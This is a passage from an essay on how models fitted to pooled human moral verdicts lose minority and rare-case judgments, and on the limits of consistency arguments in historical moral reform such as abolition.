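Researchers would first need to ask the doctor about the same patients several times, with "neither" as a possible answer, to decide whether a ranking would correct her verdicts. Suppose she chose Ana over Ben and Ben over Carl nearly every time, but Carl over Ana only 52% of the time. The cycle would then depend on a near tie, and the ranking Ana, Ben, Carl would probably be a fair summary of her views. But making her verdicts consistent is guaranteed to make them more accurate only if the true comparisons form a ranking.

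If she chose Carl over Ana nearly every time as well, the ranking would delete information. Her verdicts show that she distrusts small differences in her estimates, and no fixed exchange rate between years gained and years waited can reproduce those verdicts. If a year of waiting counts for more than a year gained, the order is Ana, Ben, Carl, and if it counts for less, the order is reversed. Researchers could show her both orders and the cycle. She might decide that small differences should count a little, and choose one of the orders. She would then be correcting her own verdicts for a reason that the three labels didn't contain.

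In Kamm's case, asking the person again wouldn't help, because they have made no mistake that a ranking could correct. The model needs the available options as input each time. It could then learn that someone may stay at home when the only alternative is to give up a kidney, but not when they could keep their promise.

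## Whose judgments disappear when one model is fitted to everyone?

A compact model fitted to everyone's verdicts tends to lose the verdicts of people who disagree with the majority, as well as verdicts that nearly everyone shares but that apply only in rare circumstances. A doctor whose own verdicts conflict can reject a proposed ranking, but when the verdicts come from thousands of people, training resolves the conflicts without giving any of them a chance to object.

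### Two ways to become an exception

Suppose 100 people judge the same pair of kidney patients. Seventy favour the patient with no criminal record. The other thirty favour the patient with a record, because he would gain more years of life and they think doctors should ignore crime. A model that always gives the more common answer would not reflect the judgment of those thirty people.

Suppose nearly everyone would give the kidney to a patient who had once donated one of her own to a stranger, but such a patient appears in only two of 1,000 cases. In the hospital's 1,000 verdicts, adding waiting times to the rule shortened the description because they explained 30 exceptions. Past donation would explain only two, so adding it to the rule would take more bits than listing those two exceptions, and the shortest description leaves it out.

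In both situations, the compact model's rule simply gets a few labels wrong. But more data would help only with the past donor. A large enough dataset will contain enough donors to make the extra feature worthwhile. Asking more people about the criminal record only makes the estimate of the 30% more precise. To keep the minority's verdict, the model needs information about who is judging or must output something other than a single verdict.

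### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical explanation of why a learner that ignores oddities does badly on rare cases. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, like the species in a collection of bird photographs. A few are common and a long tail of others are rare, so some appear in the data exactly once. He measures how far a learner has memorised an example's label like this:

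memorisation = P(model gives the label after training on the example) − P(model gives it after training without the example)

If an example that appears once comes from a subpopulation that will turn up again, memorising its label improves the model's answers for that whole subpopulation. But the example may also be an outlier that will never recur. Feldman's main point is that a learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise some useless labels to avoid missing useful ones. Labelling mistakes make this harder because, as *SoK* (2023) notes, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

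Not memorising can raise a learner's error rate substantially. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subpopulations, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit those examples does about seven percentage points worse. The increase is larger for smaller groups of people. If two groups have equally varied cases, but one supplies 50,000 examples and the other 10,000, capping memorisation at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

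These figures are based on the assumption that the labels of different subpopulations are unrelated, so nothing learned from common cases helps with rare ones. A particularist like Dancy might think ethics is somewhat like that. But if past donors deserve priority because people should return favours, a model that has learned this principle from ordinary cases might judge a donor's case correctly without having seen a case like it. How much a compact model loses on rare cases therefore depends partly on how far the moral principles in common cases also apply to rare ones.

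### What compressed networks forget

Researchers can prune a network, removing most of its weights, to see what it loses. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to recognise objects in photographs. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy fell more for some types of object than for others. On about 10% of the test images, the networks' most common answer changed.

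The researchers then had 85 people examine a sample of images without knowing which ones had a changed answer. Of the images with a changed answer, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the rest. But 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the rest. So pruning mostly affected difficult images. Since the networks hadn't trained on these images, the result doesn't show that pruning corrected any memorised mistakes.

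In a second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the networks mistook non-blond men for blond about 50% more often, and non-blond women 6% more often.

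This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 50% is a relative increase on a rate of under 1%, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both men and women. The difference by age among men is clearer, with errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men. Even before pruning, the networks failed to recognise 63% of blond men, so compression did not cause most of the errors on this rare group. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) also reports that, with suitable training, networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased.

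### When raters disagree about a ranking

Many companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if the choices depend on information the model isn't given, such as who is choosing, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random.

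Suppose people disagree about whether a doctor should tell a patient about a fatal diagnosis at once, ask him first how much he wants to know, or tell only his family.

| Option | Majority's ranking (60% of people) | Minority's ranking (40%) | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Second | First | 70% |
| Tell at once | First | Third | 60% |
| Tell only the family | Third | Second | 20% |

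Forty per cent of people prefer asking first to telling the patient at once, and everyone prefers it to telling only the family, so asking first averages 70%. The model therefore ranks it highest, although 60% of people would rather tell the patient at once. If the researchers leave out telling only the family, which is nobody's favourite, telling at once wins by 60% to 40%.

The strength of people's views does not affect either result. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, the majority gives telling at once 10 and asking first 9, while the minority thinks telling at once is cruel and gives it 0 and asking first 10. Asking first then averages 9.4 and telling at once 6.0, but with only these two options the model still prefers telling at once. The comparisons would be the same if the majority felt strongly and the minority barely cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can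 always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone.

They also point out that a Borda count rewards people for misreporting their views. If the majority in the example falsely ranked "asking first" last, that option's share would drop to 40%, and "telling at once" would win with 60%.

These problems don't arise if people differ only through random errors that affect every option equally. Under mild conditions, the model's ranking then matches the ranking by average rating. Giving strong feelings more weight is also not always better, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

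### Matching the majority but missing the split

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how well language models reproduce moral disagreement. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each post and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They asked ten models, including o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. They then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

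The average gap between models and people was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel combining all ten models. The gap was small where at least 90% of the commenters agreed, but where they split almost evenly, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. In those cases, the GPT models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

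Any model that always predicted the majority verdict would show this pattern, with a gap of 5 points where 95% of people agree and 45 points where 55% agree. The result therefore shows that the models' answers vary less than people's, but it doesn't show that the models reason worse about divisive cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models also gave a single recommendation about kidney patients even when people persistently disagreed.

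The models' reasons were also less varied. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all value mentions, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and one forum doesn't represent people in general. But newer models may still reach popular verdicts for different reasons than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time, but their choices of moral principles overlapped much less with the human raters' choices.

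### Coherent opinions for 13 countries

Fitting a separate set of coherent verdicts to each group might preserve more disagreement. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* tests this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that predict one another. The researchers had a pretrained model label claims such as "most people from Brazil would say that women should have equal rights with men". They put the labelled claims in a chat model's prompt and asked it new questions.

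They used four tasks. The first covered survey answers from Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Lebanon, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia and Turkey. The other three covered the opinions of American Democrats, Republicans and Independents, the preferences of people who like different styles of conversation, and open-ended answers on American politics. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B.

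| Task | With ICM's labels | With labels from people's actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinions by American party | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred style of conversation | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Open-ended political answers (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

ICM's labels did about as well as the labels from real answers, even though many of ICM's were wrong. Across the 13 countries, their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. To test whether coherence was responsible, the researchers randomly changed some of ICM's labels while keeping the accuracy the same. The less coherent labels did worse on all four tasks. The researchers put the difference at about eight points for the countries, but in their detailed results it is less than five (71.7% against 67.0%).

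This is good evidence that a model learns more from coherent examples than from equally accurate examples with scattered errors. But coherent errors could be stereotypes. If a model has a simplified picture of Nigerians, labels that fit that picture will predict one another well.

ICM did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. The researchers suggest that pretraining data contain too little about some populations, so they added real survey answers to the questions on which ICM was least certain. They used four answers per country, one in each of four separate runs. This raised accuracy to 70% for Nigeria, 61% for Indonesia and 76% for Britain, compared with 42%, 54% and 61% when the questions were chosen at random. A lack of data may explain the difficulty with Nigeria, but it is a less plausible explanation for Britain, since English-language text contains many British opinions. All these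 runs used the same random seed, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

The study measures how closely a model matches a group's answers, not whether those answers are morally correct. It treats the most common answer in a country's survey as the correct label. For Brazil, the correct answer to the question about women's rights is that they should be equal, because most Brazilians said so. In a country where most people said the opposite, a model would lose marks for giving Brazil's answer.

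Minority views within each country are also lost before training starts, because the labels record only the most common answer. The researchers compare their approach to reflective equilibrium, but in reflective equilibrium a person revises her own beliefs, whereas a country's labels come from many people. A country's most common answers may even contradict one another, as they did among the three authors who disagreed about the lie.

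### Ways to keep the disagreement

Designers can avoid merging the labels by predicting each person's verdicts separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) does this with a single network, which matched or beat the usual methods on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. This worked better than a majority vote. It also worked better than a model for every rater, and took less computation.

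Separate models protect minorities, but each may have too few examples of rare contexts to learn from. If the hospital's 1,000 verdicts came from ten doctors with 100 verdicts each, and the exceptions were spread evenly, a waiting-time feature would save each doctor's model only about 16 bits and still take 60 bits to state. All ten models would therefore leave out a feature that a shared model would have kept. Letting the models share some parameters reduces this problem but brings back some of the pressure towards a common view.

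Another remedy is to predict how verdicts are distributed. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Without this information, one version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden differences in how raters chose, compared with 11% and 23% when it was trained on each kind of data alone. Russo and colleagues gave models a different mix of values for each answer, drawn from the reasons people had given on the same topic. This cut the average gap from 22 points to 8. Because the reasons came from the same forum posts, the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

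A predicted split of 70 to 30 is more informative than a verdict, but it doesn't tell the doctor which patient to treat. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the designer explicitly chooses whose judgments count by deciding how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system models every rater, repeatedly draws jurors to fill those seats, predicts their votes and combines the results. If a case concerns someone's criminal record, for example, the designer could give half the seats to people who have one. Minority views then count for as much as the designer thinks they should, which is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the labels.

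Adding context as an input still requires that judgment, because a fact about the case, such as a past donation, can justify a different verdict, whereas a fact about the judge, such as her religion, usually only predicts one. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict survey answers from 11 facts about a person, including country, income, occupation and religion. Their model was right 48.6% of the time, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o. When people with identical profiles gave different answers, the researchers discarded those answers, about 9% of the samples, so the model never learned from these disagreements.

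### What the minority may have got wrong

Each of these methods preserves disagreement by reducing the pressure to resolve it. When a model takes the judge's identity as an input, two judges' opposite verdicts on the same patient no longer conflict, so training doesn't push the model to overrule either one.

A model that preserves everyone's verdicts also preserves the mistaken ones. Suppose one doctor at a hospital consistently marks down patients with foreign surnames. A shared model would probably override his verdicts, while a model with a separate output for each doctor would reproduce his prejudice. If every verdict is worth keeping, none needs correcting, and the model becomes a record of what people think. But if most of the doctors share the prejudice, the shared model overrides the fair doctors' verdicts, and moral reformers have often started out in the minority too.

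Designers can still correct some mistakes without letting the majority decide, by applying coherence pressure to each person's verdicts separately. This may remove a person's occasional slips without replacing her views with other people's. It wouldn't correct the prejudiced doctor, because his verdicts are already consistent. To challenge him, someone would have to ask what a surname has to do with who should get a kidney. The thirty people who ignored the criminal record can answer the equivalent question, since they think medical care shouldn't depend on a patient's past conduct. The seventy may still disagree after hearing this, but they would be disagreeing about a reason that neither the labels nor the size of the majority showed.

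## What do consistency arguments in moral reform show?

Asking the prejudiced doctor what a surname has to do with a kidney is an old kind of argument. Opponents of slavery asked slaveholders what skin colour had to do with freedom, and other reformers asked similar questions about sex and species. Such arguments can show that two judgments conflict, but not which one to give up, and some defenders of slavery resolved the conflict by defending slavery more consistently.

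### Moral consistency reasoning

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, who use the story of Jan and Marius, call this moral consistency reasoning. They set it out in "Moral Reasoning on the Ground" (2012) and later used it to explain moral progress in *A Better Ape* (2022). As Paulo describes it, a person has different intuitive reactions to two cases that seem alike when she thinks about them deliberately. As with Singer's pond, she then revises one reaction or looks for a difference that justifies both, and she judges by intuition whether that difference matters. Unlike reflective equilibrium, this method requires no general principle.

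Someone else often has to start the process, as Marius did with his mother. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* reports two experiments with representative British samples, in which people spotted inconsistencies in others' judgments more often than in their own.

The account doesn't settle which judgment people will revise. In *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, May discusses Americans who condemned gay people in general and then found out that a friend or relative was gay. They could accept all gay people, reject the friend or relative too, or look for a morally relevant difference. Love made that person hard to reject, and many came to accept gay people generally. But May thinks that if gay people had not already been loved and trusted members of so many communities, others might have resolved the inconsistency by rejecting the person they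 knew. Paulo observes that the argument about Jan might have failed if the family had not seen him as a fellow Norwegian, but adds that the family could then have asked whether it was right to treat Jan as an outsider.

Campbell and Kumar, quoted in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024), say that a person whose moral judgments are inconsistent should revise "the less tenable response". They say that people with accurate beliefs about the world and each other tend to revise towards inclusion and equality. For example, someone who learns that women excel in senior jobs loses one excuse for excluding them.

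This is plausible when a prejudice depends on a factual mistake. But it doesn't explain why one response is less tenable than another. The mother could not bear to give up Marius, and a slaveholder might have found giving up his way of life just as unbearable. He could also have known exactly how much enslaved people suffered and not cared.

### Four arguments for reform

Abraham Lincoln wrote a short private note on slavery, which editors usually date to 1854. He pairs the enslavement of a Black man with the enslavement of the white man who defends it, and tries out each difference the white man might offer:

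1. If lighter skin gives a right to enslave, the white man must be a slave to the first person he meets with fairer skin than his.
2. If greater intelligence gives the right, he must be a slave to the first person he meets who is cleverer.
3. If self-interest gives the right, anyone who would profit from enslaving him may do so.

Lincoln wants the slaveholder to give up the claim to own anyone. The argument needs no moral theory, only the slaveholder's refusal to be a slave himself. But it works best against justifications for slavery based on differences of degree. A slaveholder could reply that only members of a particular race may be enslaved, a rule that would never apply to him. Lincoln could ask why race should matter in itself, but a man who insisted that it did would not be contradicting himself.

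Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, attacked that reply in his speech "What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?" (1852). He said that slaveholders already admitted that enslaved people were responsible human beings. As evidence, he cited Virginia's laws, which punished 72 crimes with death if a Black man committed them, but only two of those crimes if a white man did. He also pointed out that Southern states banned teaching enslaved people to read but had no such laws about cattle.

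Douglass then compared cases. Americans honoured ancestors who had fought over a tax on tea, while taking everything enslaved workers earned. They welcomed fugitives from oppression abroad and hunted fugitives from their own plantations. He wanted his audience to keep the principles of the Declaration of Independence and give up slavery. He didn't expect argument to achieve this, and said the occasion called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument". In his view, everyone already knew that his own enslavement would be wrong.

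Mary Wollstonecraft addressed *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) to the French politician Talleyrand, who had proposed a national education system in which girls would leave school at eight. She pointed out that the men of the Revolution demanded the right to judge their own happiness but denied it to women. She challenged him to prove that women lack reason or admit that the new constitution was unjust and inconsistent.

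Wollstonecraft's opponents could point to women who seemed frivolous and poorly informed. She answered with the example of army officers. Like women of the time, they entered society before they had learned much and paid great attention to manners and dress, and she thought they had the same faults. If men with a similar upbringing turn out the same way, the upbringing is probably the cause. This argument is more informative than simply accusing opponents of inconsistency, because it tests the rival explanation that women are frivolous by nature. Later generations could also check her explanation by educating women.

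Jeremy Bentham made the case for animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argued that if skin colour is no reason to abandon someone to a tormentor, neither is the number of their legs. He added that the ability to reason or talk doesn't separate humans from animals, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. He concluded that what matters is whether a being can suffer. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer asked whether researchers would perform their experiments on an orphaned human infant with severe brain damage. If they wouldn't, but would use an animal at least as aware and as sensitive to pain, he thinks they are favouring their own species without a good reason.

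Singer wants people to treat animals better, but they could also regain consistency by treating the infant worse. Or they could defend treating the two differently. Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that the infant has rights because it belongs to a kind of being that can make moral claims, even if this infant can't. The dispute is over whether that is a relevant difference or an excuse, and both sides can be consistent.

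### Removing the contradiction the other way

In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor anonymously published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a parody of Wollstonecraft. He argued that if her reasoning justified rights for women, it also justified rights for animals, which he expected readers to find absurd. Singer opens *Animal Liberation* with this parody because he accepts Taylor's link but draws the opposite conclusion.

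Chief Justice Roger Taney used consistency against Black Americans in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the US Supreme Court held that the descendants of enslaved Africans could not be citizens. He admitted that the words "all men are created equal" would seem to cover everyone. His reasoning then went roughly as follows:

1. The men who wrote the Declaration allowed slavery, and many of them owned slaves.
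2. If "all men" had included Black people, their conduct would have flagrantly contradicted their principles.
3. They were honourable men, "incapable of asserting principles inconsistent with those on which they were acting".
4. So "all men" did not include Black people.

The conclusion follows from the premises and removes the contradiction that Douglass had described, but the third premise is weak. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration and owned slaves, wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just, which suggests that he saw a conflict. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that free Black men had been able to vote in five of the states before the Constitution was adopted. Lincoln replied in a speech that year that the founders had declared a right which the country could enforce as circumstances allowed. Taney made the founders seem more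 coherent than they were by revising the principle to fit the practice.

George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, was more thorough. In *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857), he rejected the idea that people are born with equal rights. He thought that defending only Black slavery conceded too much, because it implied that slavery in general was wrong. He argued that factory workers in England and the northern states were slaves without masters, and that they were worse off than real slaves because nobody had a duty to feed them when they were old or ill. He concluded that most people, white or Black, would be better off with a master.

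Lincoln's argument has little force against this position. It relies on the white man's certainty that nobody may enslave him, and Fitzhugh was willing to give up that certainty for white labourers. He wasn't fully consistent, because he still thought slavery suited Black people best and did not propose it for himself. But he treated Black people and white labourers more alike than most slaveholders did, and few people now would call that moral progress.

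Philosophers still disagree about which way consistency should move our judgments in one modern case, that of abortion and infanticide. Michael Tooley argued in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972) that a being has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as something that continues through time. Neither a fetus nor a newborn has such a concept. In 2012 Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva argued that killing a newborn should be permissible in all the circumstances in which abortion is, even if the baby is healthy. They reasoned that birth changes where the baby is but not what it is, and that many accepted reasons for abortion, such as the burden on a family, still apply after birth.

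Many opponents of abortion agree that abortion and infanticide are alike and conclude that both are wrong. Some defenders of abortion deny that they are alike. Mary Anne Warren argued in "The Moral Significance of Birth" (1989) that birth matters because others can then care for the baby without overriding a woman's rights over her own body. If the case for abortion depends on those rights, as in Thomson's argument about the violinist, it is consistent to accept abortion and reject infanticide. The challenge is much harder to answer if the case depends only on what a fetus lacks. A person who is surer that infanticide is wrong than of any theory about rights can reasonably treat the comparison as an objection to Tooley's theory.

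### What changed people's minds

The history of abolition suggests that noticing an inconsistency is often not enough to change what someone does. In the early 1740s an employer in New Jersey told his clerk, the Quaker John Woolman, to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman felt uneasy but wrote it, and he didn't tell his employer and the buyer that he believed slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity until the sale was being completed. He spent much of the rest of his life trying to persuade other Quakers to give up slavery, and the Philadelphia Quakers banned their members from owning slaves only in 1776.

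Elizabeth Anderson argues in her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) that moral argument alone did little to end British slavery, because people with power over others are good at explaining away reasons to give it up. In her view, abolition also required the participation of the oppressed and contention, by which she means making demands on people through actions such as petitions, boycotts and revolts. Olaudah Equiano published an account of his enslavement in 1789. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

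The revolt made slavery more expensive to maintain, and it was also evidence against the planters' claim that enslaved people were content. But the sequence doesn't prove that the revolt caused the change, because an electoral reform in 1832 had also removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament.

Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, defend a larger role for argument. Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against slavery, duelling and footbinding were familiar long before the practices ended, and Nigel Pleasants thinks abolition depended on wage labour as an alternative. Kumar and May reply that arguments can take years to work, and that learning about a practical alternative is part of reasoning because it removes an objection. They describe an experiment in which students who had studied an argument against factory farming bought slightly more meatless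 meals over the following weeks than students who had studied one about charity. They also discuss Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the anti-gay Westboro Baptist Church in 2012 after years of debate on Twitter. She says she needed the arguments, but took them seriously only because they came from people who were kind to her.

This shows that arguments can change some people, but not that they caused whole societies to change. Rehren and Blunden say that "we have no idea" whether they did. The psychological evidence that Kumar and Campbell cite for consistency reasoning consists of three papers on order effects, mostly with trolley cases. In one of those papers, reading the push case first changed the average rating of the switch case by only half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than coming to think that slavery is wrong.

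The historical evidence has other gaps. Kumar and Campbell argue that better factual knowledge led people to reason their way to better moral beliefs. To establish this, Rehren and Blunden say, historians would have to show that the same people gained the knowledge and changed their moral beliefs, that the knowledge came first, and that nothing else, such as growing prosperity or pressure to conform, caused both. Nobody has such data. Research also suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, with knowledge playing a smaller part. Rehren and Blunden conclude that the evidence should make us neither more nor less confident in the theory.

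Other accounts of moral progress put less weight on noticing contradictions. Philip Kitcher argues in *Moral Progress* (2021) that societies improve by solving problems, without approaching a fixed moral truth. He thinks past progress was slow and haphazard because the people who suffered had no say, and he recommends well-informed discussion that includes everyone affected. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when they feel safe from disease, competition and attack, and withdraw it when they feel threatened. If so, a frightened society could face the same inconsistency as a secure one but resolve it by excluding more people. May thinks feeling safe matters less than mutual trust and respect, which can exist even between hostile groups.

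These accounts disagree about causes, but they all suggest that consistency reasoning can expose a conflict between judgments without showing which one to revise. An argument like Lincoln's could show a slaveholder that his judgments clashed. Equiano's testimony, Wollstonecraft's evidence about education, and affection for a gay relative could each give someone a reason to revise one judgment rather than the other. Power could also settle the conflict without giving anyone a reason, and in the United States it took a civil war to overturn Taney's answer.

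### The arguments that lost

Most examples in this literature are successful reforms that nearly everyone now approves of. Kumar and May choose "uncontroversial cases of moral progress" to avoid disputes about what counts as progress. These examples leave out the arguments that failed and those that won but were later rejected, so they may make consistency reasoning look more reliable than it is.

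A consistency argument prevailed in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a country that asks its best citizens to die in war may ask a smaller sacrifice from others, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilisation. The Court ruled eight to one, and many reformers of the time counted such laws as progress. The justices had the same method available to them as Lincoln did, though it is easy to say today that sterilisation differs from vaccination and military service.

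Historians could reduce the bias by collecting every consistency argument in, say, one decade's pamphlets and court opinions, including the forgotten ones, and counting how many recommended a revision that we would now accept. They would still be judging the revisions by present moral beliefs, which the winners of earlier disputes helped to form. The worry about coherent fictions therefore applies to whole societies too.

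### A learner trained in 1800

Suppose that someone in 1800 trained a model on 1,000 verdicts about whether a particular person may be bought and forced to work. The people who supply the labels forbid it in all 600 cases that involve Europeans. They permit it in 380 of the 400 cases that involve Africans, and a few abolitionists forbid it in the other 20. With the same costs as in the hospital example (50 bits for a basic rule and 60 for an extra feature), the two obvious models compare as follows:

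| Model | Bits for the model | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong | 50 | 380 | 958 | 1,008 |
| Slavery is wrong unless the person is African | 110 | 20 | 141 | 251 |

The shorter description includes the racial exception and treats the abolitionists' judgments as errors, as expected when a learner takes a patterned error for a rule. The description would be shorter without the exception only if about 185 of the 400 labels on Africans (46%) already condemned slavery. Coherence pressure could therefore move an almost evenly divided society towards abolition, but it couldn't have started the movement.

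A designer could make the model treat the races alike by removing race from the inputs. In this dataset, the model would then forbid slavery for everyone, as Lincoln wanted. But the result depends on how many cases of each kind the dataset contains. If 700 of the 1,000 cases involved Africans and the labels within each group divided in the same proportions as before, 665 labels would permit slavery and 335 would forbid it. A model without race as an input would then permit slavery for everyone, including Europeans. This is something like Fitzhugh's conclusion, and the model would reach it because more of the recorded cases happened to come from plantations.

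The majority view also depends on whom the designer asks. Around 1800, enslaved people made up roughly nine tenths of Jamaica's population, so if everyone on the island had labelled their own situation, most would probably have judged it wrong. A person can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery in general, as Douglass knew. But these labels would have included judgments that planters' records left out, and in that way collecting them would have resembled the participation that Anderson thinks abolition needed.

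A language model trained on the writing of 1800 could have learned not only from labels but also from Equiano, Wollstonecraft and Bentham, and from a much larger body of writing that took slavery for granted. If its designers had trained it only to maximise coherence, it might have ended up either for or against slavery. They could instead have used it to apply the method in Lincoln's note, taking each difference that slaveholders offered to justify slavery and finding other cases in which they would reject the same rule. Slaveholders who read the results would still have had to decide whether to give up their slaves or, like Fitzhugh, the idea that free men had a right to their freedom.
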